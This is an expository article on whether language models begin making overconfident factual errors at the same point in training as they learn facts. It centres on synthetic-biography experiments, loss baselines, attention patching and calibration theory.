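# Do hallucinations emerge with knowledge early in language model training? The evidence and what it means for evaluation

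## What counts as knowledge and what counts as hallucination

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn many facts from their training text. They also state falsehoods in the same fluent, confident prose, and researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different answers, all wrong.

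Where developers should look for a remedy depends on whether a model starts to make things up only after it has learned facts, or as part of the same learning. If it starts later, the fault may lie in the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If the same learning produces both, the problem exists before that training begins.

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) gave evidence for the second view. The team, from ETH Zürich and Google DeepMind, trained small language models on biographies of invented people. As soon as the models began to recall facts about the people in the training text, they also began to give overconfident wrong answers about people who were not in it. How much this shows depends on what "knowledge", "hallucination" and "overconfident" mean, and researchers use all three words in more than one way.

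### How a language model answers a question

One of the invented people is James Frida Zhu, whose birthplace is Shanghai. Given the words "James Frida Zhu is a native of", a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the biography models had a vocabulary of about 32,000 of them. The probabilities for all the tokens add up to 1 and together form a probability distribution. The software then samples from this distribution, which means it draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the computation.

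A language model answers factual questions the same way. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a very likely next token, and after "Charles" the most probable token may well be "Darwin". The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. For example, the probability of "New York" is the probability of "New" times the probability of "York" after "New".

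A model asked where Zhu was born has a probability distribution over many cities rather than a single stored answer, and the reader sees one draw from it.

Training shapes the distribution. A model begins with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. During training it computes probabilities for the next token of a real text, and a formula measures how badly it did:

loss = −log (probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

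The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text. Suppose the text continues with "Shanghai". If the model gave Shanghai a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is 0.69. At a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6, and at a probability of 1 it is 0. After each batch of text, the training algorithm adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss measures how well the model's predictions match the text and has no separate term for whether the text is true.

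Developers apply this procedure in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training is everything afterwards. It usually includes fine-tuning on example questions and answers, and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Fine-tuning on examples can use the same objective as pretraining. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes it as next-token prediction on a much smaller and better dataset.

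*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models. The 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days of pretraining, including two short final stages on more specialised text, and about 9 days of post-training. The developers also released all of the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers can use them to ask earlier and later versions of the same model the same question about Zhu. If two changes happen between one checkpoint and the next, however, researchers can't tell from the checkpoints which came first.

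### Knowing a fact and storing a sentence

Zucchet and colleagues use the word "knowledge" only for information that a model has stored about its training data independently of the form in which the information appeared. A model that completes "James Frida Zhu is a native of" with "Shanghai" may have stored the fact, or only that string of words. If every training sentence about Zhu's birthplace used "is a native of", researchers can check which by testing the model on "was born in the city of". A model that stored the fact should still give Shanghai a high probability, while a model that stored only the original sentence would have no basis for doing so.

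Parametric knowledge is the usual name for facts that a model can recall from its weights (its parameters), without a search engine or a supplied document.

A wrong answer is harder to interpret than a right one, because the model may have the fact stored in its weights and still fail to produce it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, therefore ask each question in several ways. They count a fact as accessible if any rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces the correct answer without adding a hint or changing the weights. They tried 30 paraphrases per question and found that the labels settled after about ten. Even so, counting the questions that fail under every paraphrase gives only an upper limit on how many facts are inaccessible, since another wording might have worked.

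Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested the same distinction using steering, which alters a model's internal activity. They first sorted errors by whether the model could answer the question correctly when prompted directly. Steering then reduced errors on facts the models had by as much as 22 per cent, and errors on facts they lacked by less than 8 per cent. This gap is consistent with the sorting being roughly right, but a gap of this size could still appear if many errors were misclassified.

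Asking about invented people avoids much of this difficulty. If James Frida Zhu appears nowhere in the training data, a model can get his birthplace right only by luck, however the question is worded.

### Two ways to give a false birthplace

The word hallucination has an even wider range of uses. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. Following earlier work, it separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the real world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's input or instructions. A model that is given a biography of Zhu and summarises it wrongly makes a faithfulness error. The question of when a model learns facts concerns only factuality hallucinations.

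In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) would combine both under one definition, an inaccurate internal model of the world that becomes visible to the user. They would also require each evaluation to state the "world" it judges answers against, which is useful in practice. In the biography experiments, that world is the list of invented people and their attributes.

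Papers also differ on whether a hallucination has to be confident. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

"Confident" can describe an answer's wording or the probabilities the model gave it. Kim and colleagues call an answer confident if it expresses no explicit doubt. By that test, "James Frida Zhu is a native of Lagos" is confident even if the model gave Lagos a low probability. Zucchet and colleagues look at the probabilities, so the two tests can classify the same sentence differently. The probabilities are the better guide to training dynamics because they change measurably long before a model can express uncertainty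 in words.

It is therefore clearer to define a hallucination without reference to confidence, as a plausible but false factual statement that a language model produces. Confidence can then distinguish different kinds of hallucination. Zucchet and colleagues drew the birthplaces in their study from a list of 800 large cities, which makes the arithmetic easy. The table compares three models completing the sentence about Zhu.

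| Model's probabilities | Chance that a sampled birthplace is false | Loss when the text says Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on Shanghai, the rest spread over the other cities | 10% | 0.11 |
| 1/800 on every city | 99.9% | 6.68 |
| 0.9 on Lagos, the rest spread over the other cities | more than 99.9% | 8.99 |

The second and third models both output false birthplaces almost every time. A false city from the second is a spread-out guess, which is a false statement sampled from a distribution over many possible answers. "Lagos" from the third is an overconfident error, which is a false statement to which the model assigns a probability much higher than its chance of being right. A reader cannot tell the two apart from one reply but usually could from ten, because the second model would probably name ten different cities and the third would name Lagos about nine times.

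Their losses also differ. If all 800 cities are equally common, the lowest average loss a model can achieve with no information about Zhu is 6.68. The third model's loss on this question is higher than that because its confidence is misplaced.

A model can be overconfident in this sense even when it assigns a low probability. If it gives Lagos a probability of only 0.05 for a person it has never encountered, that is still 40 times what the evidence warrants. Zucchet and colleagues found in 2025 that their models were much less confident about unfamiliar people than about familiar ones, but the models were still overconfident about the unfamiliar people.

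*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even though they can answer the question correctly. A model that assigns high probability to the wrong city may therefore still have the right one in its weights.

### When hallucination starts depends on the kind

An untrained model produces strings of unrelated tokens, which are not hallucinations because they are not plausible statements. Once the model has learned that a city name follows "is a native of", it starts to name cities. If it has learned nothing about Zhu, it will name the wrong city about 799 times in 800. On the broad definition, then, hallucination begins before the model knows any facts about individuals.

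To make an overconfident error, the model also has to favour one city well beyond the share of people who were born there. That could in principle happen before the model recalls anyone's birthplace correctly, at the same time, or long afterwards, and we can only find out which by experiment. So "hallucinations come before knowledge" can be true of spread-out guesses while "hallucinations come with knowledge" is true of overconfident errors in the same training run.

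An early origin does not by itself explain why false statements survive in the finished chatbot after months of further work. Post-training may have removed some errors and strengthened others.

### Calibration and abstention

Researchers can't easily judge from one answer whether a model's probability is warranted, so they assess its calibration over many answers. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the analogy of a weather forecaster, whose forecasts of a 70 per cent chance of rain should be followed by rain about 70 per cent of the time.

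A calibrated model can still be wrong nearly all the time. The model that gives each city a probability of 1/800 is perfectly calibrated, because it is right about once in 800 tries, but it is useless as a source of birthplaces.

Good calibration over a whole set of questions can also hide bad calibration over part of it. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about people's birthplaces and gives each answer a probability of 0.9. The training data covered 950 of these people, and the model answers correctly for 900 of them and for none of the other 50. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence, but it is very overconfident about the 50 people missing from the training data. Two claims that seem to conflict can therefore both be true. Kalai and colleagues argue that minimising cross-entropy pushes a pretrained model towards calibration, which is a claim about averages over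 text like the training data. Zucchet and colleagues report overconfidence about people whom the training data left out.

Abstention means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions about birthplaces and guesses among 800 cities for the other 40, it will get about 60 right and 40 wrong. If it abstains on those 40 instead, it will get 60 right and none wrong. Abstaining therefore eliminates the hallucinations while barely changing the share of all questions answered correctly.

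Unlike a chatbot, the small biography models could not abstain in words, because every training sentence about a birthplace went on to name a city. Their ignorance could appear only as probability spread across cities, so we need to look at their probabilities rather than their wording.

### Kinds of evidence

Six kinds of work bear on when hallucination starts and why it lasts. In a controlled experiment such as the one with invented biographies, researchers know exactly which people a model has seen, so they can date recall and overconfidence precisely, but the models are small and the text is artificial. Theory can prove that any model that meets certain conditions must make errors at some minimum rate, but it doesn't show when in training those errors appear. Checkpoints of large models show the order of events on natural text, although it is much harder to establish what those models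 had read. Internal analysis looks for the parts of a network that respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar names, and it can support a causal claim if altering those parts changes the answers. Training experiments change the data or the objective and measure the effect on the error rate. They can show that a cause is possible, but not that it operated in any particular commercial model. Tests of finished models measure how many false statements survive and under what scoring rules, but they can't show when in training those statements first became likely.

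## How a small model learns invented biographies

In their standard experiment, Zucchet and colleagues used a program to generate 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. The program drew each attribute independently, so a model cannot infer one from another, such as James Frida Zhu's employer from Zhu's university, and has to recall each one.

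The program turned the attributes into text with sentence templates such as "[name] is a native of [birthplace]". Each attribute had 25 templates. The researchers used 20 of them in training and kept the other 5 for testing, with a different split for each person. The wording of a test sentence about Zhu therefore appeared in training with other names but never with Zhu's.

Each time Zhu appeared in training, the program picked new templates and shuffled the six sentences. With 20 templates per attribute and 720 possible orders, Zhu has about 46 billion possible biographies, so the same one almost certainly never appeared twice.

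The model was a transformer, the standard architecture for large language models, with 8 layers and 44 million parameters. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 has about 700 times as many parameters. Training ran for 16,000 steps with 128 biographies per step, for a total of 2,048,000 biographies, or an average of 32 per person.

### Why invented people?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, created the original version of this dataset, with 100,000 people and about 50 templates per attribute. They wanted to know whether a model that correctly answers a question about Abraham Lincoln extracted the answer from a biography, or whether the same question and answer appeared in its training data from the internet. Filtering out the question can't rule out the second explanation, because the filter could miss a variant in French or in bad grammar. With invented people,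 the researchers know every sentence the model was trained on.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that a model can memorise biographies almost perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about them. They trained models on everyone's biography, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked about the other half. When the training data had one biography per person, the models answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person that varied in wording and sentence order, they answered 96.6% correctly.

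To see why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read the attributes from the model's internal activity as it processed a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name. When the model had been trained on varied biographies, classifiers identified all six attributes almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text. If the sentences always come in the same order, a model can learn that whoever was born on 2 October 1996 works at Meta, without connecting either fact to a name.

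A later experiment supports this. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained a 160-million-parameter model on biographies of 120,000 invented people. With one biography per person, the model got the first token of an attribute right 96% of the time in the training text but only 15% of the time in new wordings. With five biographies per person, it scored 95% in both.

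Zucchet and colleagues found that their model also needed shuffled sentences and some variety of wording. They further changed the original design by placing the person's name and the type of attribute before the attribute value in every sentence. A model with perfect knowledge could then predict every value with certainty, so the researchers could measure recall directly from their model's predictions, without first fine-tuning each checkpoint to answer questions.

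The 32 biographies per person are few for this line of work. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a follow-up on how many facts a model can store, describes training with 1,000 exposures to each fact.

### The loss of a model that knows nobody

The main measure of recall is the attribute loss, which is the negative log probability that the model gives to a person's true attribute value, averaged over the six attributes. If a value has several tokens, the researchers sum the losses of its tokens. They also track attribute accuracy, which counts a value as correct only if the model predicts every token correctly.

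To interpret an attribute loss, we compare it with the no-knowledge baseline, which is the loss of an ideal model that knows how common each value is but nothing about any individual. For a list of *n* equally common values, this baseline is ln *n*, as in the earlier example of 800 cities.

| Attribute | Possible values | Loss without knowledge of individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 800 | 6.68 |
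| Current city | 800 | 6.68 |
| University | 200 | 5.30 |
| Major | 100 | 4.61 |
| Employer | 500 | 6.21 |
| Birth date | about 74,400 | 11.22 |
| Average | | 6.78 |

There are 200 × 12 × 31 possible dates (years × months × days), because the program allowed dates such as 31 February. The baseline loss is about 6.8 nats per attribute, where a nat is the unit of loss under the natural logarithm.

If the average loss on people from the training data falls below 6.8, the model must have learned something about individuals, but the average doesn't show which facts it has learned. For example, a model that had learned everyone's birth date and nothing else would have a loss of about 4.9.

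### Three phases

In the first, very short phase, the model learns which values go with which attribute. By the end, the attribute loss has fallen to the baseline.

The loss then plateaus at that level. During the plateau, the model writes fluent biographies, but it guesses the details from a wide range of possible values and gets only about 0.3% of them right across the six attributes.

In the third phase, the loss drops below the baseline and accuracy rises above zero as the model gradually links names to attributes. Zucchet and colleagues use this drop to mark when overconfident errors about people outside the training data appear. They repeated the main experiment with five random seeds, and the results varied little.

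The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, across populations from 4,000 to 256,000. Doubling the population halves how often each person appears, so the model leaves the plateau after seeing roughly the same number of biographies per person.

Zucchet and colleagues consider two explanations for the plateau. One is that the weights are near a saddle point, a flat region where small adjustments barely reduce the loss. The other is statistical. A model that has read one biography of Zhu cannot tell that the next will give the same birthplace, so it needs to read several. The researchers argue that the near-proportional growth supports the statistical explanation.

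The three phases also appeared at different learning rates, batch sizes (from 32 to 512) and strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They appeared in models with 163 million and 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent network, which carries information forward in a running state and has no attention. Most of these checks used a single run for each setting. None used a model larger than 400 million parameters, so they provide little evidence about how long a plateau would last in a commercial model.

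Simpler systems learn in a similar order. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a simplified attention model goes through a stage in which its answers depend only on the relation. If asked for a country's capital, it would spread its probability over capitals, regardless of which country was named. They call this a "hallucination" stage, although the errors are guesses spread over many possible answers.

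Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, trained tiny transformers on abstract sequences that contained 100 paired tokens in place of facts. The models learned where in a sequence a fact belongs before they learned which fact to put there.

### How the model retrieves a fact

The model's internal workings change during the plateau, even though attribute loss hardly changes. Each transformer layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions in the text. At each token, the model assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then takes in information from each in proportion to its weight. The feed-forward part then transforms the information at each position separately.

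Drawing on earlier studies of trained language models, Zucchet and colleagues describe the recall of a birthplace in three steps:

1. **Grouping the name.** In the first layer, attention at the last token of the name collects information from the tokens before it, so that the position of "Zhu" represents "James Frida Zhu". The surname would not be enough, because about 64 of the 64,000 people share each surname.
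2. **Looking up the person.** The feed-forward layers work like a database that returns a stored value for each key. The key is the full name, and the values are the person's attributes. The model adds this information at the position of "Zhu", before the text has asked for any particular attribute.
3. **Extracting the attribute.** After "is a native of", attention in the last layer goes back to the name, selects the birthplace and raises the probability of "Shanghai".

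Allen-Zhu and Li trained classifiers that detected all six attributes in the model's activity before the text had mentioned any of them, which fits the second step.

The third step also affects learning. Training corrects a model by sending the prediction error backwards through the network, along the same paths that carried information forwards. If attention at the end of "is a native of" goes mostly to the template words, most of the correction does too, and little reaches the position of the name, where the model needs to store the fact. Zucchet and colleagues therefore propose that the plateau lasts until the model learns to attend to the name.

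Wang and colleagues offer a reason why attention would move to the name. In their analysis of a one-layer model, a token receives less attention the more evenly its associations are spread over different answers. The words "is a native of" come before hundreds of cities, whereas the tokens of one person's name go with far fewer. When they trained such a model, the attention a token received and the diversity of its answers had a negative correlation stronger than −0.8. This would also explain why varied wording helps, because the more people each template describes, the less its words help predict any particular answer and the more the model has to rely on the name.

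### Testing the circuit by transplanting attention

To test whether attention causes the delay, Zucchet and colleagues used attention patching. They trained a reference model and saved several checkpoints between steps 0 and 16,000. Then they trained a second model on the biographies from the same initial weights, but in every layer they replaced its attention weights with those that a chosen checkpoint of the reference model computed for the same text. The reference model stayed frozen while the second model learned everything else.

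When the second model was given attention from a checkpoint taken after the plateau, it had no plateau, as expected if the plateau is the time a model takes to learn which tokens to attend to. Attention from earlier checkpoints helped less, and most of the improvement between checkpoints came during the plateau.

The exception was attention from steps 500 and 1,000, which was worse than attention from an untrained model. At that stage the reference model had just learned which values go with which attribute, a task that requires attending to the template words. Direct measurements showed that attention from the attribute position to the name was very low early in training and then rose throughout the plateau. The grouping of name tokens, however, appeared within a few hundred steps.

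The experiment also shows that the statistical explanation, a shortage of examples, can't fully explain the plateau. The second model had no plateau, even though it was trained on no more biographies of each person than the first. The number of examples a model needs seems to depend on how well its attention already works.

The researchers changed the attention and observed the effect on learning, which is good evidence that the attention a model needs for recall develops during the plateau. The evidence that this development consists of the third step above is weaker, because patching replaced the attention in every layer at once and the direct measurements are only correlational. Attention weights can also be misleading, since a high weight on a token has no effect if the information taken from it is close to zero. The recurrent network had a plateau too, so the plateau is probably caused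 by the general problem of connecting an error to the right earlier token, which attention is one way to solve.

Behnia and colleagues used the same technique on models trained on data in which each fact appeared in only one of ten templates. These models failed to recall facts in unfamiliar templates. Attention borrowed from another model taught them where facts belong but did not restore recall. Recall returned only when the researchers also transplanted the final layer, which converts internal activity into token probabilities, from a model trained on more varied data. Zucchet and colleagues used varied biographies throughout, so their models may not have had this second problem.

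### Why recall arrives suddenly

A simplified model shows how a long plateau can end in a sharp drop. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied a task in which the input is a sequence of *T* random vectors, each with *d* dimensions, and the answer depends only on the last one. The model has to learn which vector to look at and what to do with it. Let *w* be how far it has learned the mapping from that vector to the answer, and *a* the extra attention score it gives to that vector. Both start at zero, and near the start of training they grow at these rates:

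growth rate of *w* = (1 + *a*) / (*T*√*d*)

growth rate of *a* = *w* / (*T*√*d*)

At first *a* cannot grow, because *w* is zero and attending to the right vector brings no benefit. The mapping improves slowly, since the model spreads its attention over all *T* vectors. Once *w* has grown a little, *a* begins to grow too, and each speeds up the other. The loss therefore barely moves for a long time and then falls quickly. Longer sequences and more dimensions both prolong the plateau, and a small two-layer transformer showed the same trends.

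In this model the mapping starts to improve before attention does, while in the biography experiments the attention circuit forms before the feed-forward layers store most of the facts. The two results are compatible if a small amount of stored information is enough for attention to start shifting towards the names, but the biography experiments did not test this directly.

### Uneven data and a warm-up

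So far every person has appeared equally often, but in real text a few people are famous and most are obscure. Zucchet and colleagues varied the frequencies by ranking the people and choosing the person at rank *i* with probability proportional to 1/*i*^α. Everyone is equally likely at α = 0, while α = 1 gives Zipf's law, under which the top person appears twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third.

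The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population. With α = 0.7 and the standard 64,000 people, the most common person would appear about 23,000 times during training and the rarest about 10 times, compared with 32 times each under equal frequencies. The model can develop its recall circuit on the common people and then use it for everyone else. But the rare people make up most of the population, and the model learns them more slowly because they seldom appear in training. Too much imbalance also makes the model overfit to the few common people at the expense of the rest.

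The best distribution for final recall therefore depends on how much training time is available. When the population is large or training is short, the plateau takes up much of the run, and a more uneven distribution gives better recall. With longer training, equal frequencies work better.

The simplified model of Zucchet and colleagues gives a mechanism for this effect. If one vector fills the relevant position with probability *p*, the plateau shrinks by a factor of about √(*p*²*d* + (1 − *p*)²). With 64 dimensions (*d* = 64) and *p* = 0.5, it is about a quarter as long. The model quickly learns how to handle the repeated vector, which draws its attention to the right position. This helps it learn from all the other vectors. Later in training, however, learning is slower than it would have been without repetition.

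In a related earlier result, Allen-Zhu and Li found that adding "celebrities", people with many varied biographies in the training data, made it easier to extract facts about other people, who had only one biography each. A shorter plateau may partly explain this.

If uneven data helps early in training and hurts later, changing the data during training should help. Zucchet and colleagues tried a warm-up, in which the model first trains on biographies of a small group of people and then on those of the whole population, with each person appearing equally often. With 128,000 people, the model reached an attribute accuracy of 94.92%.

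The researchers then checked whether the benefit came just from having fewer people to learn. They trained another model on the same 83,000 people throughout, and it reached 97.72% on them. But it had learned nothing about the other 45,000, so its accuracy over the full 128,000 would be only 63.26%. With the warm-up, the model formed a working recall circuit early enough to learn most of the population in the time left. The researchers tried only a coarse grid of warm-up lengths and group sizes, and the best settings for this population seemed to lie outside it, so a better schedule might score higher.

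The warm-up works because later training covers everyone, including the first group. Fine-tuning a finished model only on new people quickly damages its recall of the people it learned before.

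## What the model says about people it has never seen

After a biography model has learned that James Frida Zhu comes from Shanghai, we can test it on a name that never appeared in its training text, such as James Frida Okafor. The model could reflect the lack of information about this person by spreading its probability evenly over the 800 cities, as it did for everyone during the plateau.

Zucchet and colleagues tested this with 16,000 invented people held out of the training data. Throughout training, they compared the model's predictions about these people with its predictions about people it had seen. They tracked attribute loss, attribute accuracy, the average probability of the most likely token, and the average entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 6.68 if the probability is spread evenly over 800 cities and 0 if it is all on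 one city.

As the model began to recall the people in its training data, its loss on the held-out people rose above the no-knowledge baseline of about 6.8. The model was still less confident about the held-out people than about known people, with a lower average probability for its top token and higher entropy in its predictions. The researchers show these results as curves and do not quantify the gap.

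Accuracy on the held-out people can't improve, because their attributes are random. It stays at the plateau level of about 0.3%, so a count of false answers about these people would show no change, even though the probability the model puts on those answers does change.

### Why a loss above the baseline means overconfidence

Let *p*(*v*) be the share of people whose birthplace is city *v*, and let *q*(*v*) be the probability the model gives that city for Okafor. The program chose birthplaces independently of names, so Okafor's true birthplace is a random draw from *p*. The model's expected loss is

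−Σ *p*(*v*) ln *q*(*v*) = −Σ *p*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*) + Σ *p*(*v*) ln [*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)]

where each sum runs over all the cities. The first term on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the no-knowledge baseline. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

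Therefore, no model can beat the baseline on held-out people, except by luck in a finite sample. If a model's predictions differ from the true distribution, its expected loss rises by exactly the divergence between the two. With 800 equally common cities, a model that favours some cities is overconfident about them, because it gives each a probability above 1/800 when each is right only once in 800 times. Giving probability to words that aren't cities would also raise the loss, but in the first phase the model learns which values are possible, so this should contribute little.

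The table shows the expected loss if the model favours one city and spreads the remaining probability evenly.

| Probability on the favoured city | Expected loss | Amount above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1/800 | 6.68 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 6.73 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 7.37 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 8.97 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 11.27 | 4.59 |

The loss is a blunt measure of mild overconfidence, since a probability 40 times too high adds only 0.05 to it.

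An average can also hide large differences between people. The model could be 0.68 above the baseline because it gives one city a probability of 0.5 for everyone, or because it gives one city a probability of 0.9 for about 30% of people and spreads its guesses evenly for the rest. In the second case, it would give a very confident wrong answer for a sizeable minority of unknown names and harmlessly spread its guesses for most. The published averages don't show which case is closer to the truth.

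### How much of "simultaneously" is a finding

Zucchet and colleagues give slightly different descriptions of when hallucinations begin. In the abstract, hallucinations emerge "simultaneously with knowledge"; in the main text, they start "as soon as" the model acquires knowledge; and in the appendix, they appear "shortly after the plateau phase".

The difference is probably too small to matter. The researchers saved checkpoints every 125 steps up to step 2,000 and about every 500 steps over the whole run. In 500 steps the model reads 64,000 biographies, or about one per person. If recall and overconfidence began within the same interval, the checkpoints couldn't show which came first.

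Part of the result also follows from the definitions. As long as the model ignores names, it makes the same predictions for Zhu and Okafor. The two groups' attributes come from the same lists, so the expected loss is the same for both. The expected losses can differ only once names affect the predictions, so no model can become overconfident about particular unknown people before then.

Nichani and colleagues analysed a simplified attention model that shows what happens before that point. They proved that early in training, the weights for relations, such as "capital", grow while the weights for subjects, such as country names, stay close to zero. When they trained the model on 16 subjects and 4 relations, with 8 possible answers per relation, the loss first levelled off at ln 8 (about 2.08), which is the loss from guessing evenly among the eight answers, and later fell to zero.

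Overconfidence did not have to follow recall so quickly, or at all. A model could answer "Shanghai" for Zhu and keep spreading its probability evenly over 800 cities for Okafor. Its loss would then fall on known people and stay at the baseline on held-out people for the rest of training. We would want a model that cannot say "I don't know" to behave this way.

In the experiment, when the lookup starts to work for known names, it also returns something for unknown names, so the model doesn't fall back on the overall distribution of values. This result is the basis for the claim that hallucinations emerge simultaneously with knowledge.

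Only the overconfident errors arrive with recall. Spread-out guesses are already there in the first phase.

Overconfidence begins when the plateau ends, so "early" doesn't mean the first few steps. If the population is large enough, the plateau could end late in the run.

### Why an unknown name gets a confident answer

Zucchet and colleagues leave open which people in the training data influence the model's predictions about unknown people, and what makes the model treat two people as similar, though the design of the dataset suggests part of an answer.

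The program built each full name from a list of 900 first and middle names and a list of 1,000 surnames, so an unknown name is usually a new combination of familiar parts. If the held-out names came from the same lists and every name was equally likely, each held-out person would share a surname with about 64 people in the training data. About one in five would share two of their three names with someone in that data, as James Frida Okafor does with James Frida Zhu. A lookup that responds to partial matches could return some of Zhu's attributes for Okafor.

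In the theoretical analysis by Nichani and colleagues, the vector for each subject is at right angles to all the others, so training on known subjects does not change the weights attached to a new one. They didn't test new subjects, but it follows that a new subject would contribute almost nothing to the answer, which would depend mainly on the relation. If so, recall alone is not enough to cause overconfidence about unknown names. A model must also represent known and unknown names in overlapping ways, as language models do when names share tokens.

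The training objective does little to correct this overlap. The loss covers only people in the training data, so a confident error about Okafor doesn't increase it. A person's first appearance in training does increase the loss, because the model has no basis for a confident answer. But first appearances soon become rare. With random sampling from 64,000 people, only about 20 would not yet have appeared by step 4,000, when the average person has appeared eight times.

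Zucchet and colleagues report that progressively enlarging the population had no significant effect on loss, confidence or entropy. This counts somewhat against the idea that a shortage of new names is the main cause of overconfidence, since a steady supply of new people might then be expected to reduce it. It doesn't rule the idea out, because each new person is new only once and may then appear many more times, so most of the training would still reward confident answers.

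### Does crowding narrow the confidence gap?

The model's confidence differs between known and unknown people, so its probabilities contain some information about whether it has seen a person before. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are detectable "at the population level". This conclusion is about averages, and the confidence levels for the two groups could still overlap too much to classify a single answer reliably.

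They also conjecture that the gap would shrink if a model of fixed size had to store more people. If the feed-forward layers store names as keys, storing more names with the same number of hidden neurons would push the keys closer together. An unknown name would then be harder to tell apart from known ones, so the model would answer more confidently about it. They found little change in an experiment with a growing population, but still list the effect of population size on the gap as a question for future work.

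Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, give a theoretical reason to expect such an effect. They consider a model that must distinguish a small set of true statements from a vast number of plausible false ones, and that gives each statement a confidence between 0 and 1. They prove that if memory is limited and the loss is logarithmic, the optimal model treats all the true statements alike and gives them high confidence. It gives most false statements a confidence of zero, but it gives a fraction *q* of them the same high confidence as the true ones. The memory it needs is

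bits per true statement = log₂(1/*q*)

With 10 bits per true statement, about one false statement in 1,000 gets the same confidence as the true ones. If the same memory has to hold twice as many true statements, each gets only 5 bits, and the fraction rises to one in 32.

Guo and Li then trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Some strings outside the set got scores as high as those in it. The distribution of scores required about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum, so the theory describes these models fairly well.

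If biography models behaved the same way, crowding would increase the number of unknown people about whom the model is fully confident, rather than raise its confidence slightly for all of them. The average probability of the top token would rise in both cases. Researchers would need to publish the distribution of confidence over individual people to distinguish the two cases.

However, a lack of space is unlikely to have made the standard biography model overconfident. One person's six attributes contain about 59 bits, or roughly 4 million bits for 64,000 people. Guo and Li's small transformers stored about 2 bits per parameter, and at that rate a model with 44 million parameters could hold 88 million bits. Guo and Li point out that the memory a model actually uses for a set of facts can be much smaller, but it would have to be more than 20 times smaller for space to run out.

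Another difference is that the transformers were trained on random strings labelled as false, so the loss penalised them for accepting those strings, whereas the biography models had no examples of false statements or unknown people. Guo and Li show that some confident errors remain even after training designed to remove them, which the biography models did not have.

### When a name is informative

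The divergence calculation assumes that a person's name is unrelated to their attributes, which is often untrue of real names, since a surname can be evidence of nationality.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly surnames predicted attributes in a similar dataset of 20,000 generated people, 10,000 of whom were used for pretraining. Each person received the attribute associated with their surname with probability ρ, and otherwise received one drawn at random. The paper tested several methods of detecting hallucinations, based on the model's confidence or its internal activity. Some worked well at ρ = 0, which fits the confidence gap in the earlier biography experiment. Performance dropped sharply as ρ increased, and at ρ = 0.9 most of the methods were no longer reasonably precise.

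The same calculation helps explain why. Suppose that each surname points to one of the 800 cities and ρ is 0.9. The best possible model with no knowledge of individuals would give that city a probability of about 0.9, and its expected loss would be about 1.0 instead of 6.68. It would be very confident about Okafor's birthplace, but such answers would be right about nine times in ten, so it would not be overconfident. Its wrong answers would still be hallucinations, and its confidence would not show which answers were wrong.

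On natural text, a model's high confidence about an unfamiliar person is not enough to show that it is overconfident. Researchers would also have to know how much a good guesser could infer from the name and the rest of the question.

### How far the result extends

Zucchet and colleagues call their work on hallucination "only a preliminary exploration". They used only the standard small model, with one learning rate and one random seed, and do not report the held-out test for the larger models or the recurrent network. Results varied little between seeds in the main experiment, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't show how much the confidence gap would vary.

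The training text was also much narrower than ordinary pretraining data. It covered one task and never expressed doubt, whereas internet text contains many expressions of doubt that a model might learn to produce for unfamiliar names. The experiment shows that overconfidence can arise without post-training or false training text, but it can't show how strong the effect would be in a model trained on text that expresses doubt.

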